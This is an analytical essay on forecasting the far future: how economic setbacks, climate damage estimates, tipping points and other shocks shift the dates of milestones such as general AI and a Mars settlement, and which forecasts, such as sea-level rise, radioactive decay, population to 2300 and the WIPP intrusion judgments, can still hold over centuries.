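Suppose world output normally grows by 2% a year. If a disaster permanently removes a share *L* of output and growth then carries on as before, the number of extra years the world needs to reach any given level of output is

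−ln(1 − *L*) / ln 1.02

A 20% loss of output would delay a milestone by about 11 years, however distant it is. A development that needs the output projected for 2050 would arrive around 2061, and one that needs the output projected for 2150 around 2161.

Slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. If annual growth halves from 2% to 1%, the world takes about 20 years to make the gains it would have made in 10, and about 199 years to make the gains it would have made in 100.

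A collapse may never happen, so a forecaster has to treat it as a risk instead of a fixed delay. At a constant yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of at least one collapse is 39% over one century and 78% over three. A project that needs forty more years of work has an 82% chance of finishing without a collapse, so its median date hardly moves. In the other 18% of cases, the delay lasts until people rebuild laboratories, factories and power grids, and nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

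Output is only a rough measure of scientific progress. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but the economic historian Alexander Field has argued that the 1930s were the country's most technologically progressive decade of the 20th century. Research costs about 2% of world output, so governments can protect it while the rest of the economy shrinks. A setback can also hurt research more than it hurts output, for example by closing the only factory that makes an essential instrument.

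### How much the world is likely to warm

From January to September 2026, the world was about 1.47°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, according to the World Meteorological Organization's press release *State of the climate in 2026* (2026). The European climate service Copernicus puts the chance of the full year exceeding 1.5°C at more than 99%, according to 潘 (2026) in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*. Part of the heat comes from a very strong El Niño, a natural, temporary warming of the tropical Pacific.

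In October the UN Environment Programme called a breach of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit unavoidable. The limit refers to an average over decades, so one hot year does not break it. Even in the programme's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the programme projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges.

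The climate's response adds further uncertainty. In 2025 the air contained 426.8 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If the concentration keeps rising at the past decade's average of 2.62 parts per million a year, it will reach 560, double the pre-industrial level, in about 2076. A doubling could eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, so even a forecaster who knew future emissions exactly could not say whether the effects would be bad or much worse.

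### Why estimates of the damage differ more than tenfold

One of the lowest estimates comes from DICE, an economic model that William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. For its 2023 version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, calculate the share of world output lost at a warming of *T* degrees as

0.003467 × *T*²

At 3°C of warming, the loss is 3.1% of output. About half of this comes from published studies of damage. Another 1% accounts for tipping points, and the remaining 0.5% is the economists' own allowance for everything else.

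*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) gives a figure seventeen times as large. In its main scenario, the world is 3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and output per person is 53% lower than it would be without further warming. Two other well-known estimates fall in between. A method that Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published in 2015 gives a loss of 20 to 30% by 2099, and *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) gives 8 to 13%. The last column of the table converts each loss into a delay, assuming 2% growth.

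| Estimate | Warming | Output lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3°C | 3% | Under 2 years |
| Nath and colleagues | 3.7°C | 8–13% | 4–7 years |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | High emissions | 20–30% | 11–18 years |
| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C | 53% (29–77%) | 38 years (17–74) |

The baselines differ slightly, but all these losses are relative to a world without the warming, not to today's output. With 2% growth, output in 2100 would be about 4.3 times today's. After a 53% loss it would still be twice today's, which would be a terrible waste but not a collapse of civilisation.

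Much of the gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about how long the damage lasts. In DICE, a hot year lowers output only in that year. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel assume that a warmer climate permanently changes a country's growth rate, so the losses compound.

Nath and colleagues use a simple model to show when each assumption would be right. A country builds on its own past technology and on technology from the leading countries, and ω is the share it takes from the leaders. Suppose warming makes the country 1% less effective each year at adopting and inventing technology. If ω is 1, it ends up 1% behind where it would have been. If ω is 0.1, the gap grows for decades but stops at about 10%. The gap keeps growing only if ω is zero, meaning the country learns nothing from abroad, and it then reaches roughly 40% after 50 years. Growth rates in different countries tend to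 converge, which is good evidence that ω is above zero.

Two studies also find effects that are lasting but not permanent. Nguyen (2026), in *Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output*, finds that lasting warming lowers the long-run level of output, and that the full effect takes several decades to appear. Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming*, estimate that every 0.01°C of extra warming per year reduces annual growth by 0.05 percentage points for as long as temperatures keep rising. If the extra warming were 0.02°C a year and the effect proportional, 2% growth would fall to 1.9%, and a century's gains would take 105 years.

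Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner find a larger effect in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*. Researchers usually apply the average yearly warming to every day of the year. Accounting for the seasons lowers projected mid-century growth by a further 0.05 percentage points a year, about 16% of the damage found by the usual method, which implies a total reduction of nearly 0.4 points. If growth stayed that much lower throughout, gains that would otherwise take a century would take about 123 years.

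Bilal and Känzig differ from the others mainly in the temperature they measure. Most economists compare countries within the same year, which removes anything that affects every country at once. This sensibly excludes global recessions, but also the effects of a warmer ocean on storms and droughts everywhere. When Bilal and Känzig use each country's own temperature, they, like the others, find a loss of about 3% for each degree of lasting warming. When they use the global average temperature, they find a loss of more than 20%, about half of which comes from extreme heat, drought, wind and rain.

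Bilal and Känzig found a real gap in the earlier method and published their results in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026. But there is only one global temperature per year, so they have just 60 observations in one dataset and 160 in the other, and they have to scale up the effects of small natural fluctuations to estimate the effect of a full degree. Their results also imply that people would be more than 20% richer today if the world had not warmed since 1960. This could be true, but one temperature series is not enough evidence for a loss that large and that hard to notice.

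### The retracted study in Nature

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published the most widely reported estimate of climate damage of recent years. Their paper in Nature estimated that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025).

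One group of critics found faulty data for Uzbekistan. Removing that data cut the study's projected loss for 2100 from 62% to near earlier estimates, which were about a third as large. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study greatly understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions, whose economies rise and fall together, as independent evidence.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) reports a corrected economic loss of 17% by mid-century, with a likely range of 6 to 31%, compared with the earlier range of 11 to 29%. Schötz says the corrections still ignore strong links between distant regions that belong to the same economic zone. Kotz and colleagues planned to submit a new version for peer review.

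The central estimate may still be about right, since the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes separate projections of similar size based on different data. But central banks had already used the original figures in their climate scenarios, and bad data from one country had affected the results for the whole world. A forecaster should give the revised 17% figure much less weight than its precision suggests.

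### What the damage means for research

Advanced research is done mostly in North America, Europe and East Asia, so climate disruption may delay milestones less than the loss in world output suggests. Nath and colleagues project that by 2099 warming will cut output by 21% in Sub-Saharan Africa but raise it by 0.6% in Europe. Centorrino and colleagues, however, find that no country appears immune.

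Neither result measures discovery directly. Nath and colleagues allow warming to slow progress in the leading countries, which adds nearly one percentage point to the losses they project by 2099, but they caution that they have no direct evidence about innovation. The effect of warming on innovation matters more for milestones than any figure in the table.

### Tipping points and the Atlantic circulation

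A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in the climate keeps itself going. One of the most studied candidates is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north. There the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Rain and Greenland meltwater dilute this salty water, so less of it sinks. The weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which weakens it further.

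Scientists disagree about how close the Atlantic overturning circulation is to collapse. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen extrapolated from sea temperatures to estimate that it would collapse around mid-century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues simulated extreme conditions in 34 climate models and found that Southern Ocean winds kept a weakened circulation going in all of them.

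But a weak circulation can still stop later. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continue beyond 2100 and reported in August 2025 that the deep circulation eventually shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low ones. Deep mixing typically failed decades earlier, around the middle of this century. These shares are not probabilities, because there are few models and they resemble one another. The models also leave out most of Greenland's meltwater, so they probably underestimate the risk of a shutdown. The Global Tipping Points Report of October 2025, an assessment by about 160 scientists, warned that a collapse could begin below 2°C of warming.

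A forecaster can assign a fairly low chance to a complete shutdown by 2100 and a substantial chance that people will make one unavoidable by then. A shutdown would make winters in northern Europe much colder and shift the rain belts that water farms in Africa and Asia.

Economists' estimates of climate damage barely account for tipping points. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) accuses economists of seriously misrepresenting what climate scientists say about them. DICE has since added its 1%, but in the study behind that figure, a weaker Atlantic circulation slightly reduced the total cost of warming because it cooled some countries. The study considered temperature but not simultaneous harvest failures in several regions. DICE also leaves out the speed of change, although Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) notes that faster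 change forces people to replace more infrastructure early.

### Whether researchers neglect the worst outcomes

In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers know dangerously little about how climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or human extinction. They cited a count of temperature mentions in IPCC reports, where warming of 3°C or more appeared far less often than its likelihood would justify. They also argued that harms can combine. A drought may cause a famine, the famine may help start a war, and the war may block food aid.

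Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to study these chains in what they called integrated catastrophe assessments. They gave no probability of collapse, so a forecaster can't take a yearly risk such as 0.5% from their paper.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They accepted that such risks deserve study but thought scenarios with implausibly high emissions already dominate the literature. "Climate Endgame" cited a projection, based on a high-emission scenario, that two billion people could live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today.

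The criticism weakens that projection more than it weakens the main argument. Hundreds of studies may assume extreme emissions but calculate only gradual effects, such as lower wheat yields. The world could also pass 3°C with ordinary emissions if the climate turns out to be highly sensitive to greenhouse gases. Kemp and colleagues are right that the chance of a collapse is poorly understood, but that doesn't show the chance is high.

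### Other brakes on progress

A large nuclear war could cause a collapse much faster than warming. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Smaller wars can speed up research. During the Second World War, governments funded the rapid development of jet aircraft, mass-produced penicillin and nuclear reactors, which all arrived within a few years.

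Pandemic forecasts also have a mixed record. Rees noted in 2019 that English villages kept functioning when the Black Death killed half their people, but that modern societies could face serious unrest as soon as hospitals were overwhelmed, before even 1% of people had died. Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals in several countries a year later without causing a general breakdown, though a deadlier virus could still cause the unrest Rees described. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and soon recovered, and the first vaccines were ready within a year.

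A falling population would slow progress more gradually. The economist Charles Jones argued in 2022 that if discoveries depend on the number of researchers, knowledge will eventually stagnate in a permanently shrinking population. Aron's population peak comes only in 2085, and AI that can do research would remove most of the problem. Without such AI, population decline would slow progress towards every milestone still unreached in the next century.

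If governments enforced a ten-year pause on AI development, general AI would arrive up to about ten years later. In the earlier invented example, that would delay the end of ageing by about nine years.

Shortages of electricity or chips could pause AI development without anyone deciding to. The International Energy Agency said in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could set AI back by years even if it did little lasting damage to world output.

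### How technology and climate affect each other

The technologies that climate damage might delay could also reduce that damage. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the UN's finding that since 2015, solar and wind power have continually grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Greenhouse gas emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, but have risen by only 0.8% a year since 2016.

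Removing carbon dioxide from the air is much further behind. In 2025 people emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of it. If the amount captured doubled every year from 2024's 10,000 tonnes, it would take about 19 years to reach a tenth of 2025's emissions. AI might find a cheaper capture material within months, but companies would still have to build thousands of plants and supply them with clean energy.

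AI also adds to emissions. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that this could rise to between 300 and 500 million by 2035. The upper figure is less than 1% of current greenhouse gas emissions. The agency also estimated that wide use of existing AI tools, for example to run power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy emissions by around 5% by 2035. This saving is larger but less certain, because it depends on millions of businesses changing how they work. Both estimates may be too low, given the rapid growth of AI in 2026.

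AI's effect on economic growth could be more important than either. If AI raised yearly growth from 2% to 3% until 2100, it would almost cancel even Bilal and Känzig's 53% loss, leaving output about 3% lower than it would have been with neither AI nor further warming. Faster growth could also raise emissions if the extra energy came from coal and gas. A forecaster who adjusts a date separately for climate damage and AI will therefore get the wrong answer, even if both adjustments are right.

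### Which milestones are exposed

General AI will probably arrive too soon for climate change to delay it much. According to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so ten years add about 0.2°C. By the DICE formula, a rise in warming from 1.4 to 1.6°C costs 0.2% of output, or less than six weeks of growth. At Bilal and Känzig's rate of 26% of output per degree, it costs about 5%, or just under three years of growth. AI companies could probably avoid most of that delay by outbidding other users for electricity and equipment.

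NASA's planned Moon landing and the first cargo flights to Mars are too soon for gradual warming to matter much, although a storm that wrecked a launch site could delay them by a year or two. Local disasters could also cause problems for chipmakers. In 2021, a drought in Taiwan forced them to bring in water by truck, though their factories kept running.

Later milestones are more exposed to setbacks, partly because most of the damage from past emissions is still to come. Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026) describes a study that found future costs from carbon dioxide already emitted may be at least ten times the costs so far. A treatment that slows ageing may need decades of trials, and a war or a failed health system could end a trial before it produced a result. Confirming a theory of quantum gravity could take until the next century and depends on governments paying for experiments with no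 obvious practical use, which they can easily cut when they need money to deal with floods and food prices.

A self-sufficient settlement on Mars is the milestone most exposed to these setbacks. Building it would take about fifty years of heavy launches, even at four times the present rate. Until it can support itself, a collapse on Earth would cut off its supplies and could kill everyone there.

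### Whether setbacks help or hurt the forecaster

Setbacks affect the range of possible dates more than the typical date. Suppose a milestone needs 50 more years of normal growth, which would put it in 2076. Using invented probabilities, suppose also that there is a 40% chance of no setback (2076), a 35% chance of a permanent 20% loss of output (2087), a 15% chance that growth halves (2126), and a 10% chance of a collapse that stops work for a century (2176). The median moves by only 11 years, to 2087, but there is a one in four chance that the milestone arrives in 2126 or later.

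Climate disruption and other setbacks strengthen the case against giving a precise date for anything later than general AI, but weaken the case against other detailed forecasts. Most setbacks delay milestones, so it becomes safer to forecast that there will be no self-sufficient settlement by 2100. Slower change also keeps familiar trends useful for longer. In an essay for Edge, Rees points out that medieval builders could start cathedrals that would take a century because they expected little to change within a lifetime, while people today can plan only for shorter periods. If climate damage delayed treatments for ageing from 2065 to 2090, Aron's forecast of a population peak in 2085 would be more likely to come true.

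A setback can make long-range forecasting easier by delaying technologies that would upset current trends. A collapse would not help, because it would itself change population trends as thoroughly as a cure for ageing. Gradual climate damage does help, but mostly after general AI, the milestone most likely to upset those trends, is expected to arrive. For current trends to continue for several more decades, a setback would have to hit AI directly. A war over Taiwan or an enforced pause could do that, but the timing of either is no easier to predict than the arrival of general AI.

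## Choosing what can still be forecast over centuries

A forecaster who cannot say when general AI or a Mars settlement will arrive can still make other kinds of forecast about the coming centuries. Some follow from physics and would hold true after almost any sequence of inventions. Others depend on a single growth rate, and a small error in that rate shifts the predicted date by a century.

### Changes already under way

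Sea level will keep rising for centuries even if people stop emitting greenhouse gases, because the deep ocean warms slowly and ice sheets adjust slowly to a warmer climate. In 2021 the IPCC gave these ranges for 2300, relative to the 1995–2014 average.

| Emissions | Rise by 2300 |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.3–3.1 m |
| Very high | 1.7–6.8 m |
| Very high, and Antarctica's tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight | Up to 16 m |

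The IPCC has low confidence in these figures, so the direction is much more certain than the amount. In 2018 Matthias Mengel and colleagues estimated that the sea would rise by 0.7 to 1.2 metres by 2300 even if the world reached net-zero greenhouse gas emissions and stayed there. Each five-year delay in the peak of carbon dioxide emissions adds about 20 centimetres.

The forecast could fail because ice sheets behave in ways the models miss, or because people learn to cool the planet. Measurements would reveal the failure before 2300. Satellites currently measure sea level rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year, which would add 1.2 metres by 2300 if it continued. If the rate reached 20 millimetres a year by 2100, the lower half of the low-emission range would be almost impossible.

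Radioactive decay is even more predictable. The share of a radioactive substance left after *t* years is

2^(−*t* / *h*)

where *h* is its half-life. For plutonium-239, *h* is 24,110 years, give or take about 30, so 75% of it will remain after 10,000 years. The uncertainty in the half-life changes that figure by less than 0.03 percentage points. Americium-241, with a half-life of 432 years, will have almost vanished by then. General AI would not change either number. But future people could dig up the plutonium and destroy it in a reactor, so the forecast holds only for plutonium that they leave alone.

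### Limits on growth

Physics also limits how long a trend can last. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) puts the average growth of human energy use since about 1800 at roughly 2% a year. Over a thousand years, that rate multiplies energy use by

1.02^1,000 ≈ 400 million

People used about 1.9 × 10^13 watts in 2018, or one nine-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Multiplying that by 400 million gives more than 40,000 times that sunlight. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact growth rate. At 1.5% a year, people would use about 320 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and even at 1% they would use more than twice that sunlight.

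Heat would become a problem much earlier, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use grew 2% a year, this heat would match the present warming effect of human changes to the atmosphere by about 2235. Solar panels add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but they cannot collect more sunlight than reaches Earth.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev did not think such limits would stop growth, because civilisations could expand into space. In 1964 he calculated that energy use growing by 1% a year would equal the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion stars in 5,800. He saw "no reasons why the tempo of increase in energy consumption should fall" by much (quoted in Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, 2024).

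Anyone forecasting a ceiling therefore has to specify where it applies. People could escape the limit on Earth by using energy elsewhere, but at 2% annual growth they would need the Sun's whole output in about 1,550 years. A limit on energy also doesn't automatically limit the economy, which can grow by using energy more efficiently. A ceiling gives only the latest date by which growth must slow, and energy use could stop growing in 2060 while still far below the ceiling.

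### Population and output to 2300

Population changes slowly from one decade to the next, but small differences in fertility compound over centuries. The United Nations' 2004 report *World Population to 2300* projected 9 billion people in 2300 in its middle scenario. A quarter of a child more per woman raised that to 36.4 billion, and a quarter of a child fewer lowered it to 2.3 billion. If every country had kept its fertility rate of the time, the total would have reached 134 trillion, which shows only that fertility had to change.

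The UN gave these scenarios no probabilities. Economists needed probabilities to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, because that tonne warms the planet for centuries. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, organised the most ambitious attempt to produce them, which Kevin Rennert and colleagues published in 2021 and 2022.

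The statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková extended the UN's newer probabilistic method for forecasting population to 2300. The method generates many possible futures from each country's past fertility and death rates and from what has happened in other countries. After nine population experts reviewed the first results, the statisticians adjusted the fertility assumptions. The median forecast was 7.5 billion people, with a 90% range of about 2 to 26 billion.

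Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson built a model of economic output from the records of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. It separates growth shared by the leading economies from each country's tendency to catch up or fall behind. Ten economists then answered test questions that measured how well calibrated they were, and gave their own ranges for growth up to 2300. Rennert and colleagues combined everything into 10,000 possible futures.

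The economists mostly expected growth to be slower than the past century's rate of about 2% a year, but they gave wide ranges. Small differences in annual growth compound into very large differences by 2300. Output per person would be about 4 times its 2020 level if growth averaged 0.5% a year, and about 1,000 times if it averaged 2.5%. Simple growth models were already poorly calibrated at 50 years, and there is no record to show whether even these ranges are wide enough.

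The projections do not treat AGI as a separate event. The growth model was based on a period in which people did all the research, so only the economists' highest estimates could account for AGI. Whether those estimates are high enough depends on how long AGI's effect on growth lasts. Ten years of 20% growth would raise output in 2300 about fivefold, which could easily fit within the projected range of 4 to 1,000 times. But if 20% growth lasted 38 years, output would pass the top of that range before 2100.

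The population range is almost wide enough to cover an end to ageing. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 3.9 billion in 30 years. If each generation had a fifth fewer babies than the last, which corresponds to about 1.7 children per woman, 17 billion more people would be born by 2300. If nobody died from now on, they and everyone alive today would total 25 billion. The range would fail only if people also had more children, perhaps because they had centuries to have them.

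Errors in these projections begin to show within a few years. In the projections for Resources for the Future, the median population kept growing for the rest of this century. In 2024 the UN moved the likely peak to the mid-2080s because fertility had fallen faster than it expected. The actual population in 2300 may still fall within the projected range, but the median already looks too high.

### Events already on the calendar

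For the next 25 years, a forecaster can add events whose dates are already known. A total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027. On 13 April 2029 the asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface, closer than many television satellites.

Other dates come from human decisions. On 19 January 2038, older computer systems that count the seconds since 1970 with a 32-bit number will reach 2,147,483,647, the highest count they can store. The date is certain, but the effect depends on how many of these systems engineers have replaced. China's promise to keep Hong Kong's capitalist system unchanged for fifty years ends in 2047. From 2048, any voting member of the Antarctic Treaty can ask for a conference to review the ban on mining there. Governments can change or ignore political dates like these, but people usually notice when they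 do.

Plans are a much weaker basis for forecasts than commitments of this kind. *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report Chapter 5* (2023) lists the first new landings on the Moon before 2024, a lunar village for more than 50 to 100 people before 2040, a first human landing on Mars before 2040 and a Mars base before 2061. The first date passed without a landing, and NASA is now aiming for 2028. Listing these dates alongside the eclipse confuses what someone hopes to do with what will happen.

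### Sixteen experts on the next 10,000 years

Some institutions need a forecast even though they cannot base it on a trend or a law of physics. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), near Carlsbad in New Mexico, stores plutonium-contaminated waste from the American weapons programme in a salt formation 655 metres underground. Its regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency, required evidence that the waste would stay there for 10,000 years. If nobody disturbs the site, the salt should contain the waste for far longer. The main danger is that people who have forgotten about the waste will drill into it.

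For the study reported in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991), an outside committee chose sixteen experts from fields such as law, physics, political science and futures research, and the organisers divided them into four teams. The experts toured the site and practised estimating probabilities. They then had two months to think about future societies, and each was expected to do about two weeks of work in that time. Afterwards, specialists interviewed them about the probabilities.

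The Boston team started from each way people might disturb the waste and worked backwards to the kind of society that might do it. The Southwest team worked forwards from changes in technology and political control. Washington A described four futures that differed in how much people took from the Earth, and Washington B combined different assumptions about wealth, government control, climate and resource prices.

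Two teams estimated the chance of at least one intrusion over 10,000 years at between 0.95% and 7%, depending on the team and the future it assumed. The other two estimated how many boreholes people would drill in search of resources, and got 0.86 and 0.93 per square mile. Both expected this drilling to end within 300 to 500 years. Hora and colleagues refused to combine the estimates into one number because the teams had defined intrusion differently.

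A forecast like this can contain a mistake that no event will reveal for centuries. Washington B put the chance of drilling for gas nearby in the first 200 years at 34%, and the chance that the government would fail to protect the site at 20%. Multiplying these gives 6.8%, which the report uses in one place. Elsewhere it uses 27.2%, which is 34% multiplied by 80%, the chance that protection works. The summary's estimate of 0.93 boreholes appears to come from the same slip. Using 20% throughout would cut that estimate to about a quarter of its value.

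The disagreement made little practical difference, because the regulator's guidance allowed WIPP to ignore only events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance over the whole period. Even 0.95% is 95 times that threshold, so estimates of 1% and 7% both implied that WIPP should plan for an intrusion.

WIPP's planners wanted the judgments to help calculate how much radioactive material might escape and to help a later panel design warning markers. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments of geologic disposal* describes how the experts' views on future societies, and on whether markers would survive and work, produced an intrusion rate that changes over time. Two of the four teams suggested considering no markers, because a monument might attract treasure hunters or archaeologists. The later panel disagreed, and its first principle, listed in *Expert judgment on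 markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion*, was that the site must be marked. It wanted truthful messages in several forms, on materials that nobody would want to steal.

In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped relying on experts for the drilling rate and told WIPP to assume that the surrounding region's rate over the previous hundred years would continue for 10,000 years. This gave about 47 deep boreholes per square kilometre, over a hundred times what the two teams had expected. The rule is absurd as a description of the year 9000, since the oil and gas will run out. But it is cautious and anyone can check it, and the figure rises when drilling does, having roughly doubled by 2019.

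The exercise was probably most valuable for the possibilities it uncovered. The experts thought of dams, injection wells, archaeological digs and deliberate changes to the weather, while the regulation concentrated on drilling. They also agreed that the United States was unlikely to control the site for all 10,000 years, so a safe design could not depend on guards.

### Ten versions of the year 3000

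Scenarios describe possible futures without assigning them probabilities. Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues wanted to know what signs of technology astronomers should look for on planets around other stars. Earth is the only known planet with technology, so they imagined what its technology might look like in a thousand years. They note that standard methods for building scenarios cover years or decades, and that there was no general method for covering centuries.

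Haqq-Misra and colleagues began with three features of a future society:

- Economy: most resources are scarce, or most are not.
- Politics: one person rules, a few do, everyone does, or nobody does.
- Society: people organise themselves in a hierarchy or in a distributed way.

These give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The researchers removed the self-contradictory ones, then did the same with a second grid for technology. They kept the compatible pairings of social and technological combinations, and merged similar ones until ten scenarios remained. Finally, they worked out how people in each scenario would meet their needs, and what a distant astronomer could see as a result.

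The categories are deliberately broad. A forecaster in the year 1000 could have asked whether one person, a few or many would rule today, but could not have listed communism or social democracy as possible systems. Broad categories make the method less dependent on current ideas, but they leave out much of what people would want to know.

*Blue Marble Space in 1000 Years* (Haqq-Misra, 2026) sorts the scenarios by energy use. They can be compared with the four broad outcomes in Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition. The match is loose because Bostrom's outcomes are not about energy.

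| Energy use over 1,000 years | Scenarios | Closest outcome in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | 1 | Posthuman condition |
| Slower growth | 3 | Posthuman condition or plateau |
| Stable | 3 | Plateau |
| Collapse, then stable | 2 | Plateau at a lower level |
| Growth and collapse in a cycle of about 200 years | 1 | Recurrent collapse |
| Human extinction | 0 | Extinction |

Growth continues in four of the ten scenarios, but Haqq-Misra does not rank them by likelihood, so this doesn't mean that growth has a 40% chance. Nor does Haqq-Misra expect the real future to match any scenario exactly. The scenarios can still correct astronomers' frequent assumption that advanced civilisations will be easy to see because they use more and more energy. In three of the scenarios, people have extensive technology but Earth's atmosphere looks from a distance as it did before farming.

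The set leaves out some important futures by design. All ten scenarios assume that humans survive as one species and that no other animal on Earth produces technology. Vinge's future, in which machines more intelligent than people take control of events, is not a separate scenario. Scenarios cannot be wrong in the way predictions can, but a set of them fails if it leads people to overlook what actually happens.

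Success is also hard to recognise. A 2010 Rockefeller Foundation study, described by Nielsen on the website Centauri Dreams, put political and economic alignment on one axis and the ability to adapt on another, and wrote a scenario for each of the four corners. One of them, "Lock Step", closely resembled the events of 2020, and Nielsen attributes the match to well-chosen axes. But one of four scenarios covering every corner is likely to resemble whatever happens, so a single match is weak evidence of foresight.

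Bostrom's four outcomes cover almost every possible future, so a forecast that one of them will happen is very unlikely to be wrong. An end to ageing would be enough to meet his definition of the posthuman condition, which requires at least one very large change, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people with mental abilities far beyond the present human maximum.

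Bostrom concludes that a plateau or a cycle of collapses becomes less likely the longer it has to last, because humanity must avoid both extinction and a posthuman condition the whole time. If, for illustration, the chance of reaching one or the other were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of having avoided both after a thousand years, but less than 0.01% after ten thousand. The conclusion fails if posthuman societies often fall back, or if lock-in keeps a society on its plateau. The argument also doesn't show whether humanity will go extinct or become posthuman.

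### Dating a Type I civilisation

At the other extreme, some forecasts give a single year. Blue Marble Space, which Haqq-Misra helped to found, has grown steadily for a decade, and he reports that extending this growth would make it worth a trillion dollars within a hundred years. He means this as a joke about extrapolation, but other researchers have used the same method seriously to date the progress of civilisation.

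Kardashev's scale has three levels. A Type I civilisation uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II on that of a star and Type III on that of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan filled in the gaps with the formula

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

where *P* is power in watts. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding the Great Filter*, put humanity at 0.728 in 2018. *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) gives about 0.72. This sounds almost three-quarters of the way to Type I, but the scale is logarithmic. Type I requires 10^16 watts, 526 times what people used in 2018.

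Jiang and colleagues predict that humanity will reach Type I on the Kardashev scale in 2371. They assume that fossil fuel use peaks in 2030 and falls to 1% of that peak by 2050. After that, nearly all energy comes from renewables, which grow by 2.17% a year, and nuclear power, which grows by 2.47%. They get the date by extending these two growth rates for more than three centuries.

In 2018 renewables supplied about 2.6 trillion watts and nuclear power about 0.94 trillion. Growth from these levels at the rates above gives a date of 2370, within a year of the published one. The following results show how the date shifts when both rates change by the same amount.

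| Renewables | Nuclear power | Type I reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.67% a year | 2.97% a year | 2308 |
| 2.17% | 2.47% | 2370 |
| 1.67% | 1.97% | 2465 |
| 1.17% | 1.47% | 2628 |

Changing average growth by half a percentage point moves the date by 60 to 95 years, and nobody can forecast growth over three centuries that precisely. Jonathan Jiang, the lead researcher, told Live Science that the uncertainty was probably around 100 years. His paper also warns that 2371 may be too early, since 2.47% growth is ambitious for nuclear power. *2060* (2022) criticises an earlier forecast, also for the mid-24th century, for fitting a straight line to one variable and ignoring how energy sources differ. Jiang's model separates the sources but still depends on constant growth.

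*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (Millis, 2011) gives a much wider range of dates for reaching Type I. World energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. At the average rate, civilisation would reach Type I in 2390. The date would be 2209 if annual growth were one standard deviation higher, and 6498 if it were one standard deviation lower.

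That range treats a typical good or bad year as if it could last for centuries. Good and bad years partly cancel out, and if they were independent, the error in a 27-year average would be about 0.33 points. Using that error narrows the range to roughly 2334 to 2471. But the narrower range reflects only the uncertainty in Millis's average for 1980 to 2007. It doesn't account for the possibility that the next four centuries will differ from those 27 years.

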